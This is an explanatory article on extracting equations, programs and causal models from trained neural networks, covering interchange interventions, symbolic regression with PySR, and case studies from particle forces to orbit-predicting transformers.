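# Extracting equations, programs and causal models from trained neural networks

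## What does it mean to generate a hypothesis about a network automatically?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that studies which algorithm a trained neural network runs. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes new activations from the old ones, and the last layer gives the output. Training sets the constants in this arithmetic, called weights, so no programmer has written down what they are for. Researchers who have a network's files can read every weight and activation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that the low-level causal facts about such a system are therefore, in a sense, already known. But those facts alone don't give people an explanation they can understand.

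People have usually guessed the algorithm a network uses and then checked the guess. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) write down a simple algorithm that might explain a network's behaviour, look for places in the network that might represent the algorithm's intermediate quantities, and run experiments on those places. They tried this on a version of the language model BERT they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of "every", "no" and "not every". Hypotheses were easy to find because the dataset's labels came from a logical procedure that works up a tree of phrases, and simplified versions of that procedure were natural candidates. BERT turned out to implement part of this structure. For other tasks, they recommend borrowing candidates from linguistics and cognitive science.

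This works as long as somebody understands the task. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, observe that people can propose a logic for two-digit addition because they have mastered that task. They have no comparable logic to propose for a network that takes a chain of amino acids and predicts the three-dimensional shape of the folded protein. Researchers have begun to work out what happens inside such networks. *Two Stages of Folding* (2026) describes interventions on three folding architectures that trace how biochemical information turns into geometry, and *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) traces a causal circuit inside the folding network ESMFold. But this work identifies features and stages from the activations, without starting from a known folding algorithm.

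*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls the guess-first strategy "what-then-where" and notes that it has no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test. Earlier studies tried a few handmade candidates out of a vast number of possible algorithms. *Mechanist* (2026) describes research on the mechanisms of AI as still largely manual, even as AI development becomes more automated.

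Generating a hypothesis about a network automatically means using a search procedure to propose it. A person still decides what kinds of hypotheses the procedure may propose and how to score them, but nobody has to think of the specific equation, program or causal diagram it returns. That result is still a guess. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats every description of a network component as a hypothesis until somebody has validated it, and reports that researchers in the field have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. Automation probably makes that mistake easier, because a program that runs and reproduces the data looks like a finished result.

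Some automated systems separate proposing a hypothesis from testing it. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a language model must first propose a falsifiable claim about what a component computes, which words of the input it works on, and what it contributes downstream. The claim is then validated in a separate stage. If it is refuted, the model is told to address why it failed before proposing another.

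### Two ways to add three numbers

A task small enough to do by hand makes it easier to see what such a test involves. Suppose that a network takes three numbers, x, y and z, and outputs their sum, an example that Geiger and colleagues used in their 2021 paper. Here are two accounts of what might go on inside it:

- Model A computes S = x + y first, and then outputs S + z.
- Model B computes T = y + z first, and then outputs x + T.

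Each of these is a high-level causal model, meaning a small set of named variables, with rules for computing each from others, proposed as a description of what the network computes. Both models output 6 on the input (1, 2, 3) and 18 on (7, 5, 6), and they agree on every other input because moving the brackets doesn't change a sum. A researcher who only feeds the network inputs and reads its outputs can therefore never choose between A and B. The two models also have other rivals. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) note in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, since anyone can pad an algorithm with useless steps.

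An intervention can make the two models give different outputs. It sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. In an interchange intervention, the model runs on a "base" input, but one internal variable gets the value it would have on a "source" input. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (7, 5, 6). In model A, the source value of S is 7 + 5 = 12, so the base run outputs 12 + 3 = 15. In model B, the source value of T is 5 + 6 = 11, so the base run outputs 1 + 11 = 12.

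The same operation works on the network itself. The researcher runs the network on the source input, saves the activations at some location, then runs it on the base input and replaces the activations there with the saved ones. The output should be 15 if the location carries x + y, and 12 if it carries y + z. An output of 6 suggests that the location carries nothing relevant, and an output of 18 suggests that it carries everything the answer depends on.

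One swap is not enough, as this pair of inputs shows. Between base and source, y and z both rise by 3, so a location that carried x + z would give 15, just as x + y does. A location that carried x alone would give 12, just as y + z does. With (7, 5, 4) as the source, all four outputs differ: x + y gives 15, x + z gives 13, x alone gives 12 and y + z gives 10. Researchers therefore use many pairs, and they try to pick pairs for which the rival hypotheses imply different outputs.

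We also need an alignment map to define "the location". This function specifies which activations, or which directions in activation space, carry each high-level variable. In the simplest version, which Geiger and colleagues define formally in the 2023 paper, each high-level variable has its own group of neurons, no neuron belongs to two groups, and the remaining neurons play no part in the explanation. A rule for each group translates its activations into a value of the variable.

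Real networks tend to spread one quantity over many neurons that carry other things as well, so researchers often work with directions instead. Let h be the vector of activations in the base run and s the vector at the same place in the source run, and let the columns of a matrix R be the chosen directions, all of length one and at right angles to each other. The swap then replaces h by

h + R(Rᵀs − Rᵀh).

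This gives h the source's value along the chosen directions and leaves it unchanged in every other direction. Distributed alignment search, the method that Pîslar and colleagues use, learns R by adjusting the directions until the swaps produce the outputs that the high-level model predicts. The map needs some restriction, such as this linear form, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that sufficiently flexible maps can fit any algorithm to any network under fairly weak assumptions.

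Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. If x, y and z are single digits, there are 1,000 inputs and so a million pairs of base and source. If the network and model A agree on all million pairs when S is swapped, and again when z is swapped, then model A is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that matching interventions on the two give matching results. Most tasks have too many pairs to check them all, so researchers check a sample. They also accept scores below 100%. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes such cases as approximate abstraction, with the score measuring how close the approximation is.

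Pîslar and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model that they trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10, which it learned to do perfectly. For each layer and each candidate, they then looked for 256 directions that carry the candidate's quantity, such as x + y or y + z. The three numbers can still be found separately up to layer 4, and only the total is left by layer 11. In the layers between, x + y scores better than y + z or x + z, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and has no access to z while it processes y. Still, x + y fits only partly, so the network is closer to model A than to model B but matches neither exactly. The candidate on which a layer carries the whole sum x + y + z scores perfectly at every layer. That is little evidence for the candidate, which could not have failed, because a swap that copies everything relevant from the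 source always produces the source's answer.

Swaps of this kind can also refute a plausible hypothesis. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" by adding in base ten and then converting the sum to a month. The natural guess had been that it moves six steps round a circle of twelve, because its activations for the months lie on a circle and small transformers trained on clock-style arithmetic are known to compute with circles. The researchers took activations from the middle of the network while it worked on "6+8=" and pasted the relevant directions into questions about months. Llama answered February, the month that corresponds to 14, and was about as accurate as it was without the intervention. When they instead pasted activations from the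 August question into ordinary addition problems, Llama tended to output 14 or sometimes, oddly, 114. Across all the month questions, it gave the predicted sum, with or without the extra hundred, in more than 60% of cases, and it never named a month. If Llama had moved round a circle of twelve, its activations would not have contained a 14 to paste.

### What there is to extract

An extraction method can aim at three different things, and much confusion comes from mixing them up.

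The least ambitious target is the task's input-output function. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) gave arithmetic problems to a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and searched for equations that reproduce its answers, including its mistakes. For the product of two three-digit numbers a and b, they selected the equation ab + b/(1.66 − 31.3 sin a), which is the correct answer plus a strange extra term. Such an equation can reveal systematic errors in the model's answers, but it doesn't show how the layers compute them, just as the formula x + y + z doesn't show how the network in the example computes its output.

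A second possible target is the function of one component. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, a typical component is an attention head, which determines how much each word of a text draws on each of the others. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) looked for short Python programs that take a sentence and reproduce a given head's pattern of attention on it. Such a program does provide information about the inside of the network. But it reproduces only the relation between the head's inputs and outputs, and may reach the same pattern by steps that have no counterpart in the head.

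The most ambitious target is the whole causal organisation: which intermediate quantities exist, which depend on which, and where each is located in the activations. Models A and B differ only in this. A method with this target has to produce an alignment map along with the algorithm, because without the map nobody can carry out the swaps that would test the algorithm.

### The replacement test

Researchers can test a hypothesis about a single component more directly than with an interchange intervention. They replace the component with the proposed equation or program, leave the rest of the network as it was, and measure how much the behaviour changes. This method predates automatic extraction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a study of an image network in which researchers replaced the curve-detecting parts with simple handmade ones to check that they had understood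 them.

Hayes and colleagues did this with attention heads. They replaced the attention patterns of selected heads with the programs' output and measured perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts text. Average perplexity rose by as little as 16% when they replaced the patterns of a quarter of the heads.

A small rise in perplexity means little on its own, however, because many heads contribute so little that almost any harmless surrogate could replace them. The programs should therefore be compared with deleting the heads outright. Hayes and colleagues did this for three models. In two, the programs did less damage than deletion at every level tested. In the third, TinyLlama-1.1B, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. They concluded that the heads they had replaced first, whose patterns the programs matched best, were mostly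 ones the network could nearly do without. They also inserted programs of the wrong kind, which raised perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first tenth of the heads, so a bad surrogate can do far more damage than deleting the head.

When Tan and colleagues replaced whole layers of a language model with equations, they first compressed each layer's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8 to make the search feasible. As a further control, they measured a version with the compression in place and the original layer still running. At most settings its perplexity was nearly as bad as with the equations, so the compression caused most of the damage and the equations added very little.

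The replacement test cannot show the steps by which a component computes its output. For example, replacing the entire adding network with either model A or model B never changes the output. The test can support a claim about what a component computes on the inputs tried, in the setting of the rest of the network, but a claim about the steps in between needs interchange interventions. Hayes and colleagues use that term for their replacements, but these differ from interchange interventions as defined above because the pasted values come from a program rather than from the network's own run on another input.

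### What the methods have in common

Methods for generating hypotheses fall into three families. Symbolic regression searches for a short mathematical expression that reproduces what a network or one of its components does. Program extraction returns either a finite automaton (a machine with finitely many states that changes state with each symbol it reads) or ordinary code. For example, *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) converts specially trained transformers into Python. Causal model discovery learns both the high-level variables and their locations in the activations. Saulus and colleagues take this approach, and *Latent Assembly* (2026) applies it to reusable operations inside pretrained language models.

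These methods produce results that look different, but they all need a space of candidates, a score that ranks them, a procedure for searching the space, and a test of the highest-ranked candidate.

| | Tan and colleagues | Hayes and colleagues | Saulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Expressions built from +, ×, 1/x, sin and exp | Python functions from a sentence to an attention pattern | Graphs in which a few hidden factors pass on the influence of many measured variables |
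| Score | Error, weighed against the size of the expression | Overlap with the real attention pattern | Fit to the measurements, under constraints such as sparsity |
| Search | Evolution: expressions mutate and recombine | A language model writes programs and revises the best one once | Gradient-based optimisation |
| Test | Swap the equation into the network | Swap the program into the network | Compare with the known factors of synthetic systems |

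The score used to select a hypothesis and the test of that hypothesis have to be different measurements, or at least use different data. When Hayes and colleagues select a program for its overlap with a head's attention pattern, the overlap shows only that the program can imitate the pattern. Swapping the program into the network can still prove it wrong. The danger of circularity is greater with distributed alignment search, because the training procedure maximises agreement on the same swaps that serve as evidence. Only pairs of inputs left out of training can test the hypothesis.

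If the search space leaves out the right hypothesis, no test of the other candidates can make up for it. The operators in the table are the defaults in Tan and colleagues' software, and they don't include "if". If a component follows one rule for small inputs and another for large ones, the search will still return an equation, which will probably be long and contain a sine, and may fit rather well.

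## How is an equation extracted from a trained network?

In symbolic distillation, a researcher picks one component of a trained network, runs the network on many inputs, and records the numbers that enter and leave the component. Five thousand such input-output pairs were enough in several of the experiments below. The researcher then looks for a formula that fits the pairs, without using the component's weights. If the component outputs several numbers, each gets its own formula.

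Symbolic regression searches for a formula and fits its constants, whereas ordinary regression only fits the constants in a formula that somebody has already chosen, such as the slope and intercept of a straight line. Tan and colleagues use PySR, an open-source symbolic regression program that searches by imitating evolution.

### The search

PySR stores each formula as a tree. In the tree for 2.9·x·x + 0.1, the plus sign is at the top, with 0.1 on one branch and 2.9·x·x on the other. The product branches again until only constants and variables remain. This tree has seven nodes: one plus sign, two multiplication signs, two constants and two copies of x. PySR measures a formula's complexity by its number of nodes. Users can make some operators count for more, and Tan and colleagues count a sine or an exponential as three nodes.

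The search starts with several separate populations of formulas and repeats the following steps:

1. PySR draws a few formulas from a population, usually two, and compares them on a mixture of accuracy and complexity. The better one usually wins, but the worse one sometimes does, which keeps alive formulas that may need another change or two before they fit.
2. It copies the winner and alters the copy. A mutation changes, adds or removes a node, so that x·x might become x + x. A crossover exchanges branches with another good formula.
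3. It accepts or rejects the altered copy with a probability that depends on how good the copy is.
4. After a round of such contests, it may simplify formulas, for instance by rewriting x + x + x as 3x, and tune their constants to the data. Without this tuning, a formula of the right shape with the wrong constants would look bad and probably die out.
5. From time to time, formulas migrate from one population to another.

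As it searches, PySR records the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity. The formulas that no other formula beats on both simplicity and accuracy make up the Pareto front. The search returns a list of candidates ranging from short and crude to long and accurate, and a person or a selection rule must then choose one. The list may not contain the best formula of each size, because the search tries only a tiny fraction of the possible formulas.

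### Choosing one equation

PySR's selection score rewards a formula for a large drop in error at a small cost in complexity. For formula j on the front, with formula j − 1 as the next simpler one, the score is

−ln(errorⱼ / errorⱼ₋₁) / (complexityⱼ − complexityⱼ₋₁).

The numbers in this small front are invented. The component has two inputs, x and z.

| Formula | Complexity | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
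| 2.4 | 1 | 2.00 | – |
| 3.1·x | 3 | 1.60 | 0.11 |
| 2.9·x·x | 5 | 0.20 | 1.04 |
| 2.9·x·x + 0.1 | 7 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 2.9·x·x + 0.1·sin(z) | 12 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The error falls by a factor of eight between the second row and the third. The logarithm of 8 is 2.08, and the third formula has two more nodes than the second, so its score is 1.04, by far the highest. The last formula is the most accurate, but it adds five more nodes for a small improvement. If the component really did add a small wave in z, selecting by score would leave it out. A researcher who suspects this can choose any other formula from the front.

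### How a network makes the search smaller

Nothing so far requires a network, since PySR could search the original data directly. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, the work from which later symbolic distillation descends, explain why the detour is worthwhile. Suppose that a quantity y depends on a hundred items, and that the true relation is

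y = a(b(x₁) + b(x₂) + … + b(x₁₀₀)).

A direct search has to find the functions a and b together, because a candidate for a can only be tested with a candidate for b. If there are N candidates for each, there are N² pairs, so a billion candidates for each gives 10¹⁸ pairs.

Suppose a network has the same shape as the formula: one part processes each item, the results are summed, and a second part turns the sum into y. Training fits both parts at once by making small adjustments to the weights, which works well for neural networks. The researcher can then record the inputs and outputs of each part and search for a and b separately, which leaves 2N candidates, or two billion. However, someone has to know in advance that the relation has this shape.

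Cranmer and colleagues also applied an older symbolic regression program, Eureqa, directly to the raw data from a simulation of six particles that attract one another. The formula it returned for the acceleration of particle 2 fit the data poorly. It contained coordinates of particles 1, 4 and 6, but no masses and not even the position of particle 2.

### Forces between particles

The networks in these experiments are graph networks, which treat each particle as a node and each pair of particles as an edge. An edge function takes the properties of two particles and returns a list of numbers, called a message. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and a node function uses the total to predict the particle's acceleration. This resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which a particle's acceleration is the sum of the forces from its neighbours divided by its mass. But training only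 rewards correct accelerations, so the messages don't have to be forces.

There is a mathematical reason why they might become forces anyway. Write e₁ and e₂ for the messages from two neighbours, f₁ and f₂ for the true forces, and g for the node function, and leave mass aside. If the network is right when both neighbours are present, then g(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂. If it is also right when only one of them is present, then g(e₁) = f₁ and g(e₂) = f₂. It follows that

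g(e₁ + e₂) = g(e₁) + g(e₂),

which means that g is linear. When a message has as many components as the force, g normally has an inverse, and each message is then a linear transformation of the force: perhaps stretched or rotated, but with the same formula inside. When a message has 100 components and the force has two, many different messages produce the same force, and the network has no reason to prefer a tidy one. The argument assumes perfect predictions for any number of particles, which no real network makes, so experiments have to show whether it holds in practice.

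Cranmer and colleagues therefore compared four treatments of the message. In the standard network, the message had 100 components and no restriction. In the bottleneck network, it had two or three, matching the dimension of the simulated space. The other two treatments started from 100 components and added a penalty during training. The L1 penalty pushes components towards zero, and the KL penalty pulls each one towards random noise unless it carries useful information. Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison and added a fifth treatment, pruning. Both groups used an electric-style force between charges, a spring force, and two forces that fall off as 1/r and 1/r² with distance r. Each count below is out of eight.

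| Treatment of the message | Cranmer and colleagues: force laws recovered, in two and three dimensions | Tan and colleagues: message components with the right formula, in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 4 |
| KL penalty | 4 | 4 |
| L1 penalty | 6 | 6 |
| Bottleneck | 8 | 8 |
| Pruning | not tried | 8 |

The second column is more lenient because it includes formulas with a small stray constant and formulas that contain only one of the two spatial directions. Networks with few active components do better in both columns. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference between the standard and bottleneck networks. On the two-dimensional spring, Cranmer and colleagues measured nearly identical prediction errors for the standard and bottleneck networks (0.047 and 0.046), but recovered the law only from the bottleneck network. A network can predict the motion accurately and still represent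 the force in a form that the search cannot find.

Pruning starts with 100 message components and removes components during training. At intervals, the software runs about 10,000 examples through the edge function and permanently sets the components that vary least to zero. Pruning ends about two thirds of the way through training, so the network has time to adapt. Tan and colleagues present this as a way to match the bottleneck without knowing the system's dimension beforehand. In these experiments, however, pruning stopped at two components, the dimension of the simulated world. If the dimension were unknown, one would presumably have to prune until the predictions got worse.

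The recovered formulas are recognisable once one allows for the linear transformation. For the spring, Cranmer and colleagues obtained

0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025,

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the particles. Apart from the tiny constant and a rounding difference, this is (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(r − 1)/r, the force of a spring with a resting length of 1, measured along one slanted direction. The 0.60 and 1.36 have no physical meaning. They show only how this particular network happened to orient its message.

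For the 1/r² force, the final choice from the published front depends on a small difference in score. The most accurate formulas contain both Δx and Δy, and one of these, at complexity 20, has an error of 18.4. The formula −142m₂Δy/r³, at complexity 12, omits Δx and has an error of 160. It still scores higher by the measure given above, 0.44 to 0.42, because it greatly improves on the even less accurate formula before it. PySR's default setting guards against this by first excluding formulas whose error is more than 1.5 times the lowest on the front, including the shorter formula here, and then applying the score to the rest.

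These formulas also omit m₁, the mass of the particle that feels the force, and include only m₂, the mass of the one that exerts it, although the force depends on both. Tan and colleagues found the same omission in their own results for the 1/r and 1/r² forces, and they explain it by noting that the network can divide up the calculation in two ways. Its edge function can compute forces, which the node function adds up and divides by m₁. Or the edge function can compute accelerations directly, in which case m₁ cancels out and the node function only has to pass on the total. Both arrangements give the same predictions, but the distilled formula shows which one the network learned. The missing mass is therefore probably a correct description of the edge function rather than a failure of the search.

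### A formula for dark matter

The researchers knew the law beforehand in all these simulations, but Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem for which nobody had an exact formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and cosmologists want to predict how dense the matter around a halo is from the properties of the halo and its neighbours. The researchers took 215,854 halos from a simulation of the universe and connected all those within about 150 million light years of each other, which gave some 30 million edges. They then trained a graph network with the L1 penalty to predict each halo's overdensity δ, the excess of matter relative to the average.

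Of the 100 message components, 99 barely varied at all, so the whole influence of a neighbour passed through a single number. Symbolic regression on the edge and node functions, with the two results joined together, gave

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dᵢⱼ)^C₇).

Here Mᵢ is the mass of the halo, Mⱼ the mass of a neighbour, dᵢⱼ the distance between them, and C₁ to C₇ are constants. The researchers kept the form of the formula but refitted its constants to the original data, because errors had built up over two rounds of approximation. The refitted formula had an average error of 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula they designed by hand using the usual reasoning in the field, and 0.421 for a constant guess.

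Although the two formulas look different, both add up the masses of neighbours within a roughly fixed radius. In the distilled formula, this cutoff arises because the fitted value of C₇ is about 20. A number raised to the twentieth power is close to zero below 1 and very large above it, so the sum counts neighbours almost fully up to a certain distance and leaves out those beyond it. The main novelty of the distilled formula is that it divides this sum by an expression that grows with the halo's own mass, whereas the hand-designed formula multiplies it by such an expression.

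The researchers then hid the densest fifth of the halos, trained a new network on the rest, and distilled it again. The search returned a formula of the same form. On the training halos, the network had an error of 0.0634, lower than the formula's 0.0811. On the hidden halos, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.0892. This is good evidence that the formula captures something about dark matter. It also suggests that the formula and the network behave differently outside the training data, which is a problem for a researcher who wants to know what the network does, but not for a scientist who wants a law.

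### Ten data points

A network can also help by supplying data. Tan and colleagues trained physics-informed neural networks, whose training penalises wrong predictions and violations of a differential equation that the researchers supply. They trained them on three textbook systems, using ten measured points for each network: heat spreading along a rod, a vibrating wave, and an oscillator that gradually comes to rest. An ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same ten points without the differential equation, predicted much worse.

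Ten points are very few for symbolic regression, since many formulas pass close to all of them. But a trained network gives an output for any position and time, so the researchers drew 5,000 points from each network and ran PySR on those.

| System | True solution | Distilled formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | sin(3.142x) · e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t) |
| Wave | sin(3.142x) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) |
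| Oscillator | 1.005 · e^(−2t) · cos(19.90t − 0.100) | e^(−2.000t) · cos(19.625t) |

The first two formulas are nearly exact. The third omits a small shift in timing and partly compensates with a slightly wrong frequency. For heat and the wave, the networks also had to estimate one physical constant, and the formulas give it slightly more accurately than the networks' estimates. For example, the rod's true rate of heat diffusion was 0.200, the network's estimate was 0.196, and the formula implies 0.201.

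This is a limited discovery because the researchers gave the networks the governing equations during training, so PySR found a solution to a known equation. They also chose the operators with some knowledge of the answer, adding cosine only for the two systems whose solutions contain it. Still, the experiment shows that when a network has learned a simple function accurately, distillation can recover that function almost exactly.

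### Smoother networks

Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, argue that ordinary networks are hard to distil into formulas because the functions they learn are jagged, while short formulas tend to be smooth. One measure of jaggedness is how much the output changes when the inputs change slightly. On a dataset of Californian house prices, this sensitivity averaged 34.9 for an ordinary network and 0.63 for a formula that symbolic regression had fitted directly to the data. However, the formula was much less accurate, with an R² of 0.43 against the network's 0.77. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than the average price.

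They therefore added a penalty for jaggedness to the network's training. They used two versions. The Jacobian penalty discourages large changes in output for small changes in input at the training points, while the Lipschitz penalty limits the size of the weights in each layer, which limits how steep the function can be anywhere. On the house prices, a moderate Jacobian penalty reduced the network's sensitivity to input changes from 34.9 to 0.39, but also reduced its R² from 0.77 to 0.56. The network was now both smoother and more accurate than the directly fitted formula.

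The researchers then distilled ordinary and smoothed networks on 20 datasets, with 50 trials on each. The R² of the distilled formulas rose by an average of 0.053 with the Jacobian penalty and 0.036 with the Lipschitz penalty. R² improved on every dataset, but by very different amounts. Three datasets account for more than half of the total gain with the Jacobian penalty, including a football player dataset where R² rose from 0.11 to 0.33. The gain was about 0.03 on a typical dataset and 0.0015 on a power plant dataset, where the ordinary pipeline already reached 0.909. The researchers could also choose from eight penalty strengths for the smoothed networks, which may explain part of their advantage. These runs used a simpler search program than PySR, but a check with PySR on the house prices showed the same trade-off between accuracy and smoothness.

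Smoothing takes little extra compute and seems to help when the goal is a readable formula for the data. It is less useful for explaining an existing network, because the smoothing penalty is applied during training and so produces a different network. Dhar and colleagues also score the formulas by how well they predict the data, so a better score does not mean that the formula describes the original, jagged network more faithfully.

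### Fit at single points and fit over time

Even with a suitable network, the most accurate formula on the front may not be the one to use. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) encountered this problem in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, while searching for safety violations in a control system. In their test case, a neural network adjusts the current in a coil to hold a magnet floating above it at a chosen height. They wanted to find, with as few experiments as possible, a sequence of commands that would make the magnet violate its specification, for instance by taking too long to settle.

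The researchers first trained a second network on recorded runs to predict how fast the magnet's state changes. They then distilled this network into formulas, which are easier to use in the mathematical search for bad commands. Distillation scores each formula on how well it reproduces the rate of change at separate moments, and the formula that scored best had complexity 30. But a formula of complexity 23 did better when the researchers simulated complete runs and compared them with the recorded ones.

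The two measures can disagree because a simulation feeds each result into the next step. A small error that always pushes the simulated magnet in the same direction can carry it far from where it should be, while larger errors in varying directions may cancel out. Kötz and colleagues therefore choose the formula with the smallest error over whole runs. They also discard any formula that doesn't respond to the commands or becomes unstable in simulation, two faults that a good fit at separate moments can hide. Accuracy over whole runs improved with complexity up to about 25 and then levelled off, so their result doesn't show that shorter formulas are better in general.

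The chosen formulas were accurate enough for their purpose. In one example, the search found commands for which the formula predicted a violation of 2.13, on a scale of how badly the magnet breaks its specification. When the researchers gave the same commands to the original system, the violation was 2.01.

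## Does an equation that fits a network describe its computation?

An equation distilled from a network can be right in three different ways:

- It can be true of the world, as Newton's law of gravitation is.
- It can predict the network's outputs, including the wrong ones.
- It can describe how the network works inside: which quantities it computes and how it combines them.

Symbolic regression measures only how well an equation predicts outputs, and only on the inputs the researcher recorded. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls matching the network's outputs behavioural faithfulness and matching its computational steps explanatory faithfulness. Experiments show that an equation can have one kind of faithfulness without the other, and that it can be closer to the truth than the network it came from.

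### Transformers that predict orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the motion of planets. They simulated ten million solar systems under Newton's laws, each with a star and up to ten planets, and wrote each out as a sequence of positions. The transformer learned to predict the next position in systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999.

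To test whether the network had learned the law of gravitation, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², the researchers trained it further to output the strength of the force between a planet and its star. For this they used 9,000 two-body systems, plus two known forces from each of 1,000 test systems. They then used PySR to search for a formula relating 1,000 of the network's predictions to the true masses and distances. They ran this search on five different samples of predictions, which they call galaxies.

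| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

As a control, the researchers built a much simpler predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities and based its predictions on the two most similar training cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from these predictions all five times. This is good evidence that the transformer's force predictions did not follow Newton's law, since the search could find the law in predictions that did.

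Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample is harder to accept. All five samples came from one trained network, which computes one function, so five unrelated formulas can't all describe it. The formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 can never vary by as much as a factor of two, because the cosine of a number between −1 and 1 always lies between 0.54 and 1. In the simulated systems, the size of the orbits alone can change the true force by a factor of almost 20,000. They give the formulas without their errors, but most likely the search found no short formula that fit and returned whatever scored best.

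These formulas also describe the network's outputs on a new task, after extra training, so we can learn little from them about how the original network predicts orbits. The force experiment suggests that the original network does not compute forces. But its predicted orbits match a Newtonian simulation almost perfectly, so someone who distilled equations from those orbits might well recover Newton's laws and conclude that it does.

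In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way the original transformer received positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin had its own list of numbers, which started out random. Even after training, the best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from these lists had an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can hardly compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

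They then trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves and varied how many past positions the network could use. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, since they determine the planet's position and velocity. A hundred positions allow Kepler's method, which fits an ellipse to the path so far and continues the curve. With two positions, a linear formula could predict the force from the network's activations with an R² of about 0.999, but the parameters of the ellipse with only about 0.9. With a hundred positions, the R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse parameters and 0.9 for the force.

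Both networks predict the same orbits, so an equation fitted to their outputs could not show which method either one used, except perhaps through their errors, since the network with the longer history was more accurate. The evidence from their activations is also limited, because a network may not use a quantity that researchers can read off its activations, and the rival quantity could also be read fairly well, with an R² of 0.9. Interchange interventions on the force and on the ellipse would be a stronger test. Liu and colleagues also had to know in advance which quantities to look for, and they suggest removing that requirement by using symbolic regression on the activations.

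### When the equation beats the network

Distillation can also produce an equation that is more accurate than its source. Tan and colleagues showed this with the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, in which tiny differences grow until two nearly identical starting points lead to completely different paths. In their version, three quantities change at the rates

x′ = 10(y − x), y′ = x(28 − z) − y, z′ = xy − 2.7z.

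They mixed the three quantities into ten measurements and trained a network to predict how fast the measurements change. A linear layer compresses the ten measurements to three numbers, a small network in the middle computes the rates of change of those three, and another linear layer converts these into rates of change for the ten measurements. All the training data came from one long trajectory. They then distilled the middle network into three equations.

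On a later stretch of the same trajectory, the network had a mean squared error of 8.2 and the equations had 15.7. Both errors are small compared with the data's variance of about 8,600. But on 200 new trajectories from random starting points, the equations had a substantially lower average error than the network. Tan and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to the one trajectory it was trained on, learning piecemeal rules that fail elsewhere.

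The distilled equations are not the Lorenz equations either. The formulas should look different, because the compression can stretch, rotate and mix the original coordinates. But two of the distilled equations contain products of three variables. The Lorenz equations never multiply more than two together, and no linear change of coordinates can alter that. So the distilled equations only approximate both the system and the network, though on new trajectories they are closer to the system than the network is.

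An equation that copied a network exactly would make the same errors. If the equation's average absolute error is lower than the network's, their outputs must differ on average by at least the difference between those two errors. On the dark matter halos that Cranmer and colleagues held out from training, the network's average absolute error was 0.142 and the equation's was 0.0892. Their outputs therefore differ by at least 0.053 on average, which is more than half of the equation's error. Some of that difference may come from refitting the equation's constants to the data.

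In some cases, the network may compute something like the equation with added noise, which distillation removes. But it might instead combine many local rules that happen to follow the same curve, and distillation would produce the same equation. The equation may be better science and still describe the network less faithfully, because it leaves out the network's failures on new trajectories.

### Arithmetic with a sine in it

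Tan and colleagues wanted the equations they fitted to Llama's arithmetic to reflect the model's mistakes. Besides multiplication, they tested adding three-digit numbers, counting the ones in a six-digit string of ones and zeros, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. For every task except counting, the correct formula was on the Pareto front, but a more complicated one had a better PySR score. They interpret the extra terms as signs of systematic error.

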